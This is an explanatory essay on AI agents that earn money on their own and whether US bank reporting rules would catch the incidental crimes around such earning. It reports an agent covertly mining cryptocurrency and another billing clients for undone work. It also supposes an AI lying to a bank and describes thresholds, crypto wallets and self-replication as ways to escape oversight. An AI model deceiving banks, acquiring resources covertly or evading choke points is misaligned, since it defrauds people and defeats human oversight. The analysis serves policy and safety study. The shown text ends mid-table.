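# Incidental crimes in AI-controlled earning and the duty to report suspicious activity

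## What does it mean for an AI to earn money lawfully?

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out multi-step tasks by browsing websites, writing and running code, sending email and making payments. *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that some business owners now use agents in place of employees, for work ranging from answering sales email to monitoring the finances. As long as the owner chooses what to sell and where the money goes, the agent is a tool and the income belongs to the owner as usual. The legal questions become harder when the owner no longer makes those choices.

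AI-controlled earning is income from a business in which an AI system makes the working decisions, including what to do with the money. The business can be as dull as translation or software repair. But "lawful" has two senses here, and they come apart easily. A service can be perfectly legal to sell, and yet someone may have lied to a bank to open the account that receives the fees, or moved the money without a license, or never declared it. These are incidental crimes: offenses in getting, holding, moving or failing to declare money when the goods or services sold are themselves legal. (Selling stolen passwords is not an incidental crime, because there the sale itself is illegal.)

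The distinction matters because US banks must already report many suspected crimes to the government. Congress and the Treasury wrote these reporting rules with human criminals in mind, but the rules might also cover AI-controlled earning if an AI cannot earn much money without an incidental crime. They may rarely apply if an AI can earn money without such crimes.

### From a delegated tool to an agent that pays its own costs

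*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of independence from a human owner. At Level 1, a human sponsor supplies the accounts, computing power and means of payment, and can stop the agent by revoking a password. A Level 2 agent holds and spends its own funds and covers its own costs. At Level 3, it can also rent new servers and start copies of itself, which makes it hard to stop once copies appear faster than anyone takes them down. A Level 4 agent also rewrites its own strategies, tools and code, so it can keep operating when platforms change their rules.

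The line between Levels 1 and 2 is a break-even condition:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq M + T + S + F + W$$

The left side is the revenue R that the agent can expect over some period, such as a week. The right side lists its costs over the same period: running the model, or inference (M), outside tools and services (T), rented servers and storage (S), cryptocurrency transaction fees (F), and work wasted on failures and retries (W). The formula leaves out tax, which a lawful business would have to pay, and the fee for a human who acts as the owner, which a business that hires a front would have to pay. The real threshold is therefore somewhat higher than the one in the formula.

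Level 2 agents also have what Qu and colleagues call a choke point. Each runs on a particular host or through an account that someone opened with proof of identity, and shutting down that host or account can disable the agent, however much money it has.

Whether earning is AI-controlled depends on who makes the decisions, so it does not correspond exactly to these levels, where the step from Level 1 to Level 2 depends largely on who pays. An agent whose sponsor covers every bill can still choose its clients, prices and purchases. A close example is Luna, an agent that runs a shop in San Francisco for Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses. Fortune (2026) reported that Luna hired two full-time workers, but that Andon Labs is their formal employer. The shop is roughly Level 1 in Qu and colleagues' scheme because a solvent human company backs the agent, even though an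 AI makes many of the decisions.

Financial firms have been building products for both ends of the range. At the delegated end, the payments company Ant International introduced a business account from which agents can move money within set permissions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026). Meow Technologies went much further with a platform that lets an agent create and fully administer a business bank account, as The Next Web reported in *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents*. In May the company added business formation. Arvanaghi (2026), in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company*, advertised that each agent can run its own limited liability company (LLC), with its own account and card. He writes that the agent "walks you through" the steps, so a human still takes part at the start, but the product doesn't require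 her to do much afterwards.

In recent public tests, AI agents did not cover their costs. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ran fifteen real businesses, and every one lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card and 77 hours. Together they took in $825.91 from 12 sales and lost $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models, which was probably large. In a test of similar length, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents with $300 each earned nothing, and one billed strangers for work it had not done. The seven agents spent about $360 on real-world transactions and about $2,800 on inference.

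Freelance work looks more promising, though it is not yet a comfortable source of income. The Remote Labor Index is a set of real freelance projects on which human judges compare an AI's work with a paid professional's. In April, the highest success rate Qu and colleagues could cite was 2.5%. The best model now reaches 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The testers gave that model up to $150 per project. If an agent took every job and spent the full $150 on each, it would spend about $950 for each piece of work that matched the professional's, so the retry term can be large.

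But a real agent need not take every job. Qu and colleagues argue against the view that self-funding is out of reach, because an agent only has to be profitable in some narrow line of work, or some of the time. Programming is the obvious candidate, because models are good at it and clients can test the result. Three days is also very little time to build a business. The losses are good evidence that it was hard for AI-controlled agents to earn money in late 2026, but only weak evidence about how a programming agent with months to find clients would do.

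### Why honest income worries anyone

An AI is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Money would help with almost any such aim, so *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) treats it as a likely intermediate goal even for a system whose final goal has nothing to do with money. The paper cites a case at Alibaba in which an agent under development opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency, though no one had told it to.

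One thing an AI can buy with money is computing power. METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, listed making money and spending it on more computing power among the abilities an AI would need to copy itself and survive without human support (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*). The agents it tested that year managed only the easiest of 12 much simpler tasks. Prices have since fallen. Qu and colleagues cite a developer's figure of roughly one dollar an hour to run one recent model. At that rate, $12,000 a month would keep about sixteen copies running around the clock.

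The other is human help. AI agents can already use websites to hire people for physical tasks, and those people can sign, carry, install or vouch for things that software cannot.

Kinniment and colleagues gave "freelance work or cybercrime" as examples of how an AI might make money. The two are interchangeable as sources of income, but cybercrime is much easier to notice because victims complain, while satisfied clients have no reason to call the police. Qu and colleagues worry that agents under pressure to earn will drift toward illegal work where it pays better. That may well happen, but an AI that does so becomes a target for ordinary policing. An AI that keeps to honest work could gather resources for years without committing an obvious crime. Incidental crimes would matter most in this case because they may be the only offenses it commits.

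### Suspicious activity reports and predicate offenses

A suspicious activity report (SAR) is a confidential report that a financial institution files with the US Treasury when legal conditions for suspicion are met. It goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that writes the reporting rules and receives the reports. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, or OCC, which supervises national banks, describes two triggers for them: known or suspected crimes above certain thresholds, and transactions over $5,000 that the bank suspects of involving money laundering or of violating the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law on financial records and reporting. (What counts as enough suspicion is a legal question of its own.)

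Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *What is a Suspicious Activity Report (SAR)?*, a law firm's guide, lists banks, credit unions, securities and futures firms, casinos and money services businesses among those that must file. Money services businesses include many firms that transmit money for others. A software client who pays an AI's invoice is in none of these categories and does not have to file a report.

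Law enforcement agencies and financial regulators read suspicious activity reports (SARs). Under FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Report Supporting Documentation* (2007), an institution must also give its supporting records to FinCEN or an appropriate law enforcement or supervisory agency on request. The institution may not tell the customer that a report exists. A SAR is a tip, not an accusation, and filing one does not in itself freeze an account or stop a payment. Even a perfect reporting system would only bring an AI's business to the attention of an official, who would then have to decide whether to pursue it.

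Money laundering is, roughly, dealing in the proceeds of an earlier crime, often to disguise where they came from. A crime whose proceeds can be the subject of a laundering charge is called a predicate offense. If a client pays $1,200 because of a fraud, the $1,200 is proceeds. If the client pays $1,200 for honest work and the owner later hides it from the tax authorities, the money was lawful when it arrived, and a laundering charge is much harder to support. A bank may have to report in either case, since the first of the OCC's triggers covers suspected crimes whether or not anyone laundered the money.

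### The argument in premises

The case for thinking that current law already deals with AI-controlled earning runs as follows.

1. To earn at scale, an AI needs an account, an owner of record, a way to move funds and a taxpayer.
2. At least one of these will involve a crime.
3. Financial institutions must report suspected crime.
4. So existing reporting duties already reach AI-controlled earning.

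There are good reasons to accept Premise 1. Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* notes that an AI agent has no legal personhood, cannot be sued in its own name and holds no legal title to assets. Some person or company therefore has to hold them. This could change. Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and a co-author proposed in Fortune (2026) that the law should "wrap AI in legal form". One of the two had argued in 2023 that nothing in the law of several states clearly prevents an AI from operating a company with no human in charge. Cryptocurrency also casts doubt on the premise, because whoever holds the keys to a wallet can spend from it without being anyone's customer.

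The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which makes the strong claim that AI-controlled earning will always involve a crime. It obviously can, but a single way of earning that involves no crime would disprove the premise. Premise 3 is broadly true, but a bank's duty to report depends on the facts it has. The premises therefore don't fully establish the conclusion, because a crime can occur that no bank has reason to suspect. Even a reportable crime, meaning one that the law requires an institution to report given the facts it has, may go unreported if nobody there puts those facts together.

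| Step in the argument | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Premise 1: the four needs | Who owes tax on the income? Can an AI earn and hold money without a bank or a company? |
| Premise 2: a crime in at least one | Can there be a crime if no human intended it? Does opening an account require a lie? Is it a crime to name a human as the owner? When does moving money require a license? When is not paying tax a crime? Is it fraud to do good work while posing as a person? Can an AI avoid all of these crimes? |
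| Premise 3: the duty to report | Which facts oblige a bank to file a report? |
| From premise 3 to the conclusion | Would anyone notice the crime and report it? Do existing duties then cover AI-controlled earning? |

### One business, five owners

Suppose an AI sells programming work. It finds ten clients, writes and tests their code, and invoices them. The clients are satisfied and together pay $12,000 a month into the account of a US LLC with a single owner. The AI decides which jobs to accept and how to spend the income. The work is the same in all five variants below, but they differ in who, if anyone, is responsible for it.

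1. Informed owner. A real woman owns the company, knows what the AI does, supervises it and files her taxes. Luna's shop is a larger relative of this arrangement, with a company in the owner's place.
2. Deceived owner. The owner is real and honest, but she does not know how much the AI decides or earns. She may have set it up for a small side project and stopped looking.
3. Owner in name only. A real person lends her name for a monthly fee and has no control over the company or its money.
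4. False identity. The owner of record is an invention, or is a real person whose identity someone stole.
5. Wallet only. There is no company and no bank account. Clients pay in cryptocurrency, to a wallet whose keys the AI holds.

Premise 2 is hardest to defend in the first variant, because it is not immediately clear what the crime would be. It seems easiest to defend in the fourth.

The fifth replaces the bank with a cryptocurrency wallet that the AI controls. Marino and Juels call banks a chokepoint, because banks and the governments overseeing them can monitor payments, halt them or freeze an account. The wallet has no such point built in. Outside control is possible mainly at the exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into dollars, and an AI that pays for its servers in cryptocurrency has less need of them. Even here a human may be taking a share. Qu and colleagues expect early self-funding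 agents to split their income with their developers, who want the profit, and a developer who receives part of $12,000 a month has her own income to declare.

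## Which facts oblige a bank to file a report?

Two rules could oblige a US bank to report the $12,000 a month that the AI's programming business brings in. One, from FinCEN, applies to every bank and covers suspicious transactions. The other, from the agencies that supervise banks, covers suspected federal crimes. Neither rule mentions AI or depends on who makes a customer's business decisions. Learning that an AI ran the business would probably not oblige a bank to report it unless the bank also had some reason to suspect a crime or found a transaction it couldn't explain.

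### FinCEN's rule on suspicious transactions

FinCEN's rule, section 1020.320 of Title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations, applies to transactions that a customer completes or attempts. The current text is in the government's online edition of the code (eCFR), under *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*. A bank must file a SAR when the transaction is large enough, the bank has enough ground for suspicion, and the suspicion is of a kind that the rule lists.

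The minimum for a required report is $5,000, and related transactions can count together. In the example, each of the ten clients pays about $1,200 a month, so no single payment reaches the minimum, but the fifth brings the total to about $6,000. Banks may report smaller transactions, and the law protects them from liability to the customer for filing a report, whether or not it was required.

The duty to report requires that the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that something on the list has happened. Knowledge and suspicion depend on what the bank's staff actually think, while "reason to suspect" depends on what they should have concluded from the facts in front of them. Some commenters objected to this wording when FinCEN proposed it, and FinCEN replied in *Amendment to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations; Requirement To Report Suspicious Transactions* (1996) that it wanted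 to bring due diligence into reporting. A bank therefore can't escape the duty by ignoring evidence that a customer's Social Security number belongs to someone else. But it probably doesn't have to report what careful staff could not have found out. If a nominal owner presents her own genuine documents and the payments look ordinary, the bank may have no reason to suspect that she doesn't control the company.

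A bank that has doubts can question the customer, as long as it doesn't reveal that a SAR exists. In September 2026 FinCEN and the bank regulators confirmed that a bank may ask about the purpose of a transaction or the source of funds, according to *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Morrison Foerster. A false answer can make a report more likely, because FinCEN listed information that a bank finds to be false among the facts that indicate it should file.

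The rule lists three kinds of suspicion, or limbs:

- **Illegal funds.** The transaction involves money "derived from illegal activities", or its purpose is to hide such money, including who owns or controls it, as part of a plan to break or evade federal law or avoid a federal reporting requirement.
- **Evasion.** The purpose of the transaction is to get around the Bank Secrecy Act or its regulations. The standard example is a series of cash deposits, each just below the amount that a bank must report.
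- **No apparent purpose.** The transaction has "no business or apparent lawful purpose", or is out of character for this customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts. Payments for working code do have a fairly obvious explanation.

The illegal-funds limb covers hiding who owns or controls money only if the money came from illegal activity. An owner in name only conceals who controls $12,000 a month in lawfully earned fees. A bank that discovered this would have found concealment, a common sign of laundering, but no illegal money. It might well suspect that the money was illegal too, since people rarely pay for a front without a reason. The bank would then have to file, even if the suspicion turned out to be wrong.

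Banks also asked FinCEN whether money from an activity that only state law prohibits would count. In response, FinCEN added the word "federal" to the limb. But it warned that state crimes still matter where federal statutes rely on them, as those on money laundering and unlicensed money transmission do. For example, moving money for customers without a state license can be a federal crime.

The bank has 30 calendar days to file, starting when it first detects facts that may justify a report. If it has no suspect by then, it gets another 30 days to identify one, for a maximum of 60. A business that brings in $12,000 a month could receive another $24,000 between detection and a timely report. If the violation needs immediate attention, such as an ongoing laundering scheme, the bank must also telephone law enforcement at once. FinCEN had originally proposed to count from the date of the transaction,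 but changed this because a bank's screening systems may detect a problem only later.

### The regulators' rule on suspected crimes

The OCC's rule for national banks appears in eCFR's *Suspicious Activity Report*. Wolters Kluwer's *Source of the rules*, a compliance guide, lists the equivalent rules from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the Federal Reserve and the National Credit Union Administration, which together cover state banks and credit unions. One SAR satisfies both FinCEN's rule and the rule of the bank's regulator.

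The OCC's rule repeats FinCEN's three limbs with small differences in wording, but it also requires a bank to report suspected federal crimes. This added duty applies when the bank detects a known or suspected federal crime that someone committed or attempted against it, or that involved a transaction through it. The bank must also believe that it was an actual or potential victim, or that someone used it to facilitate a criminal transaction. The money doesn't have to come from a crime. The OCC's rule is probably the more important of the two for AI-controlled earning, because a false statement to a bank can be a crime against the bank even if every client got what they paid for.

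This part of the rule, however, does not include the phrase "reason to suspect." The duty depends on what the bank has detected and believes, so a bank can somewhat more easily say that it never had to file.

The minimum amount depends on whether the bank has a suspect:

| Filer and ground for the report | Minimum amount |
|---|---|
| Bank: a transaction within one of FinCEN's three limbs | $5,000 |
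| Bank: a suspected federal crime, with a possible suspect | $5,000 |
| Bank: a suspected federal crime, with no suspect | $25,000 |
| Bank: a suspected federal crime in which one of its own insiders took part | Any amount |
| Money services business: a suspicious transaction | $2,000 |

The two figures for suspected crimes matter most in the false identity variant. Suppose the bank discovers that the owner of record doesn't exist. It has good evidence of a crime but may have no suspect, in which case the $25,000 minimum applies. If the bank treats all the deposits as part of one violation, the business reaches that amount with its 21st payment of $1,200, at the start of the third month. With a suspect, the fifth payment would have been enough. Under the rule, a bank that works out who is behind an alias must report the true identity together with the alias and its identification numbers.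 The rule has no equivalent for a customer with no human being behind the alias. The $5,000 minimum in FinCEN's own rule doesn't depend on having a suspect, so a bank that could fit the case into one of the three limbs would have to report it sooner.

Money services businesses, which include many cryptocurrency exchanges, have a lower reporting minimum than banks. eCFR's *Reports by money services businesses of suspicious transactions* sets it at $2,000, the total of just two payments in the example, and exempts check cashers from the duty. The rule also has an additional ground for reporting, any use of the business to facilitate criminal activity, which covers some of what the regulators' rule covers for banks. Money services businesses have 30 days to file, with no extension to look for a suspect. The rule would apply when the AI that keeps its own cryptocurrency wallet sold its cryptocurrency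 for dollars through a covered exchange.

All of these amounts are old. The OCC (1996) raised its own minimum for cases with a suspect from $1,000 to $5,000 thirty years ago, and prices have roughly doubled since. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Treasury might raise the reporting thresholds and consider how long a bank has known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). The Treasury doesn't seem to have done either yet. Morrison Foerster listed no such change in late October, and NASCUS, an association of state credit union supervisors, lists none in its *Treasury and FinCEN Proposed Rules, Comment Letters, and Summaries*.

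FinCEN's broader overhaul of banks' compliance programs was still a proposal in October, according to *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026), and the consulting firm K2 Integrity notes that it would leave SAR requirements unchanged. On November 17, FinCEN proposed new rules on what banks must find out about their customers (FDIC, 2026), and comments will stay open into 2027. The amounts in the table therefore appear to have been in force at the start of December 2026.

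Higher thresholds would make little difference in the example. If the Treasury doubled the $5,000 minimum, the business would still pass it in the first month, with its ninth payment. Allowances for long-standing customers could matter more, because an AI might use an account that its owner opened years earlier for another purpose.

### Why the timing of the crime matters

Suppose the business opens its account in March, earns fees from April to December, and declares none of them the following year. A crime could happen at any of these stages, but the bank's duty to report differs between them.

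Some crimes produce the money. If the AI bills a client for work it never did, as one agent in Bottleneck Labs' test did, and the client pays, the money comes from fraud and is "derived from illegal activities" from the moment it arrives. The illegal-funds limb covers both the deposit and a later payment out of that money, such as rent on a server.

Other crimes give access to an account. If someone lies to the bank in March to open an account, the lie may be a crime against the bank, but the clients who pay from April onwards are paying for code that works. Their fees are probably not "derived from" the lie, because it persuaded the bank to open the account and didn't persuade any client to pay. There is a case for the opposite reading, since without the lie there would be no account and perhaps no fees. The question matters less under the regulators' rule, because a suspected federal crime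 against the bank is reportable whatever the source of the money.

The evasion limb could also apply to a lie at account opening. Regulations that implement the Bank Secrecy Act require banks to identify their customers, and a false name is a way around those regulations. But the limb refers to transactions, and the definition of a transaction that FinCEN adopted in 1996 lists deposits, withdrawals, transfers and loans, among other things, but not the opening of an account. A bank would therefore have to argue that the later deposits were themselves a means of evasion. In practice, a compliance officer who had discovered a false identity would file a report and would be unlikely to spend long on this point.

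A tax crime happens after the money is earned. When a client pays in April, nobody has yet failed to declare anything, and the bank can't tell from the payment what the owner will put on her tax return. The fees are therefore lawful money, even if she later leaves them off the return. (Whether the unpaid tax itself counts as proceeds is disputed, and depends partly on how she evaded it.) The regulators' rule can still apply, because tax evasion is a federal crime and a customer can use a bank account to carry it out. But a bank doesn't normally see its customers' tax returns, so it often won't know that the income went undeclared, which is the fact that would make it suspicious.

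Unlicensed money transmission happens while the money is moving. If the AI, without the required license, charges strangers to forward their money, its fees come from a crime even if the money it forwards came from legal sources. It is a separate question whether an AI that moves only its own earnings commits the offense.

| Offense | When it happens | FinCEN's rule for banks | Regulators' rule |
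|---|---|---|---|
| False statement at account opening | Before the money arrives | Evasion, if the lie defeats the identity checks | Applies: a suspected crime against the bank |
| Misrepresented ownership | At account opening, or when the bank asks later | Evasion, on the same argument; illegal funds only if the hidden owner's money comes from crime | Applies if the misrepresentation is a federal crime |
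| Unlicensed money transmission | While the money moves | Illegal funds, at least for the fees | Applies: a suspected crime through the bank |
| Tax evasion | After the money arrives | No clear fit; no apparent purpose, if the owner moves money around in ways the bank can't explain | Applies if she uses the account to evade federal tax |
| Wire fraud | Before the client pays, or as the client pays | Illegal funds | Applies: a suspected crime through the bank |

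Wire fraud is the only offense in the table that makes the whole income illegal. This weakens the argument that existing duties already cover AI-controlled earning, because an AI that does good work for satisfied clients has the least need to commit wire fraud. For the other offenses, the bank usually has to learn something about the customer, because the payments alone look like ordinary business.

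In the UK, the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 requires people who work in banks and other regulated firms to report when they know or suspect, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that someone is laundering money. This duty has no minimum amount. Laundering includes dealing with the proceeds of any crime, so a UK bank doesn't need to check whether the offense is on a list of predicate offenses or breaks national rather than local law.

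The UK Act also covers property obtained "in connection with" a crime, not only as a result of it. This makes it easier to argue that fees paid into an account opened by fraud are criminal property. But the duty to report still arises only if the bank suspects that somebody has gained something from a crime. Under the American regulators' rule, a bank must report a suspected federal crime even if it doesn't suspect that anybody gained from it, provided that the crime was large enough and was aimed at the bank or passed through it.

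### State-licensed cannabis

US banks already have to report some businesses that trade openly, hold a license and have satisfied customers. When FinCEN published *BSA Expectations Regarding Marijuana-Related Businesses* (2014), 20 states and the District of Columbia had legalized some marijuana activity, but federal law still prohibited growing or selling the drug. FinCEN reasoned that money from these sales is derived from illegal activity, even where state law permits them. A bank that serves a marijuana business must therefore file SARs on it, subject to the usual thresholds, even if the business has a state license and the bank does not doubt its honesty.

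FinCEN created three labels so that investigators could tell these reports apart:

- A bank files a "Marijuana Limited" report if it reasonably believes that the business complies with state law and doesn't touch on any of the Justice Department's enforcement priorities, such as sales to minors or revenue for gangs. The report names the business and the related parties, gives their addresses, and notes that the bank is filing only because of the type of business and has found nothing else suspicious.
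- A "Marijuana Priority" report is for a business that does seem to break state law or touch on one of those priorities. It needs full details, including the dates and amounts of the transactions.
- A "Marijuana Termination" report explains why the bank is closing the account in order to keep its anti-money-laundering program effective. If the business is trying to move to another bank, FinCEN urges the first bank to warn the second where the rules on information sharing allow it.

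To choose between "Limited" and "Priority", a bank has to check the license with the state, read the license application and work out what sales to expect. It also has to keep watching the account. Two of FinCEN's warning signs would fit some AI-controlled businesses quite well: people who seem to be acting for undisclosed parties, and a company that uses a bland name such as "consulting" or "holding" to conceal what it does.

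In January 2018 the Justice Department withdrew the memorandum on marijuana enforcement priorities that the report categories were based on, but the duty to report remains. That June, the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2018) reported FinCEN's confirmation that banks must keep updating their "Marijuana Limited" reports, which some were failing to do. Federal rescheduling, which moves a drug to a less restrictive category of controlled drugs, affects the duty only so far as it makes the sales lawful. A drug in a less restrictive category can still be illegal to sell without federal registration or a prescription, and a bank that handled the income from such sales would still be handling money from a federal crime.

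The comparison with AI fails on this point. A marijuana shop's crime is the sale, so all of its revenue is illegal, and the bank learns of the crime as soon as it learns what the shop sells. Selling programming is not itself a crime, so a bank could know exactly what a programming business sells, and who writes the code, without finding any illegal money.

The cannabis case suggests that if Congress made it a crime for an AI to run a business without a responsible human, income from such a business would probably fall within the illegal-funds limb of the reporting rule, with no need to change the rule. Banks would have a harder job than they have with cannabis, because they would have no state license to look up and an invoice for software would not show who wrote it.

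### Workers without authorization

A closer precedent is the joint advisory that FinCEN (2026) and three bank regulators issued on June 5, 2026, about the employment of workers without work authorization. The work itself, such as building houses, picking crops or cleaning hotels, is lawful. The crimes are in how employers hire, document and pay the workers, and they overlap heavily with the incidental crimes that an AI might commit.

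In the typical scheme, a labor broker sets up a shell company, sometimes with a nominee listed as its owner. A construction firm writes checks to the shell company for drywall or painting work that the shell company never does. The broker cashes or deposits the checks, keeps a fee of 4 to 10 percent, and pays the workers in cash, by check or through a payment app. Nobody withholds payroll tax. The shell company is often also an unregistered money services business, because it moves money for others. Separately, some workers use stolen Social Security numbers to get jobs, bank accounts and loans.

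The advisory cites a case that involved several of these offenses. Iris Villafranca and Osman Donaldo Zapata ran shell companies that cashed about $89 million in checks for construction subcontractors between 2015 and 2022, costing the government more than $38 million. Both pleaded guilty to conspiracy to defraud the United States and conspiracy to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business, and Villafranca also admitted to filing false tax returns. In April 2026 a court sentenced her to 17 years in prison.

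FinCEN asks banks to put a particular key term in any SAR that relates to such schemes, and gives 18 red flags to look out for. Some are specific to the trades involved, such as a large construction company with almost no payroll. Others could easily appear in an AI-controlled business with a false or nominal owner:

- a Social Security number that doesn't match the government's records;
- an owner with no known background in the company or its industry;
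- a new company with little or no online presence and other signs of being a shell;
- large deposits from clients, with little sign of any payments to the tax authorities.

These flags lead to reports. According to FinCEN, financial institutions reported more than $2.5 billion in suspicious activity connected with off-the-books payroll schemes in 2025. The advisory is therefore reasonable evidence for part of the argument about AI, that banks do report crimes surrounding lawful work when they know what pattern to look for.

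But the pattern is typical of human labor, with many workers, frequent small payments, a lot of cash, and a payroll that is too small for the amount of work. The AI's programming business has ten clients, electronic payments and no employees. Having no payroll is normal for a software company with one owner, though it would be suspicious in a construction firm of the same size. Federal law also prohibits knowingly hiring a worker who lacks work authorization, so the employer may be committing a crime even if she pays every tax and tells the bank the truth. An informed owner who uses an AI, pays her taxes and tells the bank the truth breaks no comparable law.

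FinCEN and the regulators also note that no single red flag proves anything and that the list doesn't change what the law requires. But the list still affects whether a bank had "reason to suspect", because a bank that has read it will find it harder to say later that it saw nothing odd in facts that match it.

Regulators could presumably copy one part of the advisory for AI quite easily, without waiting for Congress. Foreign nationals who can't get a Social Security number may get an Individual Taxpayer Identification Number from the tax authorities so that they can pay tax. Having one is legal, and banks may accept it when they open an account. The regulators nevertheless encouraged banks to consider whether a customer's use of one is a risk factor, and did so 17 days after a presidential order told the Treasury to issue the advisory. If they did the same for signs that an AI controls an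 account, banks would look harder at such customers, but would still have to find something besides the AI's control of the account before they were obliged to report.

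## Can there be a crime if no human intended it?

The bank regulators' rule applies to suspected federal crimes. A false statement is usually a crime only if the person who made it had a guilty state of mind. If an AI makes the statement and no human knows about it, there may be no crime, although a bank might still have to file a report.

The deceived owner is the hardest case. Suppose she opened the LLC's account honestly, for a small side project, and gave an AI agent access to the company's email and bank login. A year later the business brings in $12,000 a month. The bank emails a routine questionnaire asking who does the work, and the AI replies that the owner writes all the code herself. The answer is false, and no human being has read it. (Assume that it matters to the bank.)

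### The mental element

Criminal lawyers divide most offenses into an act and a mental element, or mens rea. The Model Penal Code, a template that many US states have drawn on, has four mental states. Applied to the questionnaire, they look like this:

- She acts purposely if she wants to mislead the bank and tells the AI to do it.
- She acts knowingly if she reads the reply, sees that it is false and lets the AI send it.
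- She acts recklessly if she is aware of a serious risk that the agent will make things up, and lets it write to the bank anyway.
- She acts negligently if she never thinks about the risk but a careful owner would have.

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, note that all of these mental states except negligence require an inquiry into what the defendant actually thought. Most incidental crimes require at least knowledge, and criminal tax law requires willfulness, a stricter standard. An owner who was only careless about what her agent told the bank has probably committed none of these crimes.

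The AI can't supply the missing state of mind. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) states that wherever the law has ruled, it treats AI systems as objects, like property, and not as subjects with rights and duties. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) describes a startup founder who leaves a team of unsupervised agents to do market research, build a prototype and write forecasts for investors. If the forecasts are misleading, the agent that wrote them may have done something that would be fraud if a human had done it. But the agent is not a legal person, and it is hard to hold the founder responsible for what it did on its own. Kolt calls such agents "de facto" subjects of law because in practice they either comply with the law or break it, whatever their legal status.

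### Looking for a guilty human

If the owner told the AI to write the false answer, she is guilty and the AI was her instrument. Federal law punishes a person who willfully causes a criminal act as if she had done it herself. The informed owner's case is a little less simple, because she knows that an AI runs the business but may not know about this particular answer.

Courts also convict people who made sure not to learn the facts. The US Supreme Court described this rule, willful blindness, in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case in which it borrowed the rule from criminal law. The defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. An owner who suspects that the agent has been lying to the bank, and sets up a filter that sends the bank's emails straight to the agent, is probably willfully blind, while one who just never opens her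 bank statements is careless. If an owner avoids finding out how much the business earns but never suspects that it has lied to anyone, she is not willfully blind to the lies.

The company is another candidate. A company has no mind, but the Supreme Court approved criminal liability for companies in 1909, and courts attribute to a company what its employees do and intend in the course of their work. As *Operational Agency* (2026) argues, this still requires a human with guilty intent. An AI is not an employee, and Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents are not agents in the common-law sense either, meaning people who act for someone else with legal effect. The LLC in the example has no staff, so it probably knows only what its owner knows. A prosecutor might reply that the false answer is in the company's own sent mail, and O'Keefe and colleagues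 mention a rule that a company is on notice of what its records contain. But that rule comes from a civil case and would be weak support for a fraud conviction. UK law is narrower still where an offense requires a particular mental state. Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains that a court then looks only at the few senior people who make up the company's "controlling mind and will".

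The model's developer has almost certainly never heard of this LLC. Krook thinks a developer who foresaw a crime and built no safeguards could be negligent, but notes that the common law is reluctant to punish people for failing to act. Civil courts have been more willing to hold developers to account. Qu and colleagues mention that in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability lawsuit proceed against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. But a claim for damages doesn't require the same mental element as a crime, so winning one wouldn't show that a crime had occurred. The answer would change if a firm sold an agent with built-in instructions to tell banks that a human does the work, because somebody at that firm would have intended the lie, even if the owner and the model's developer knew nothing about it.

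### Human helpers who know nothing

AI agents can also involve people with no other connection to the business. RentAHuman is a website where agents post jobs for humans, such as taking a photograph, tasting a food product or attending a meeting in person. In February 2026 an agent used it to look for someone to hand its user a cold Pepsi at the door of a club in Barcelona. Krook reports that some users call the site a scam, but agents can also hire through ordinary freelance platforms such as Fiverr and Upwork if their users give them a login and a way to pay.

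A helper's guilt depends on what she knows. Suppose the AI pays someone to collect an envelope from a mailbox, and the envelope contains the company's new bank card. She has helped the business but has no idea that anything is wrong. If the AI instead pays her to tell the bank on a video call that she owns the company, she knows she is lying. A helper who suspects something and decides not to ask falls between these two cases, and UK law may treat this as knowledge.

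Lawyers call a person in the first position an innocent agent, meaning someone who unknowingly carries out another person's crime. In an old English case that Krook retells, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder, although he had not given the child the apple himself, and did not convict his wife.

The doctrine shifts guilt from the innocent person to whoever used her. If the owner is behind the plan, the doctrine makes her guilty of what she did through the helper and the AI. But if the AI made the plan on its own, there is no person the doctrine can hold guilty.

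Prosecutors may be tempted to charge whichever human was closest to the harm. *Operational Agency* recounts that after an Uber self-driving test car killed someone in 2018, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and charged the safety driver. The charge was negligent homicide, which requires only carelessness. Charging the closest human would work much less well for a false statement to a bank, because the prosecutor has to show that the person knew it was false.

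### Krook's responsibility gap

Krook calls the result a responsibility gap, a term that Andreas Matthias coined in 2004 for harm done by a machine whose maker could neither predict nor control it. The paper's introduction announces three scenarios: an agent with a lawful goal that commits a crime on its own, an anonymous user whose intentions nobody can establish, and a team of agents that hires humans. The analysis, which relies mostly on UK law, adds a user who deliberately sets an agent to commit a crime, and a group of users who share control. It asks of each scenario who would be criminally liable:

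| Scenario | User | AI agent | Developer | Human helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
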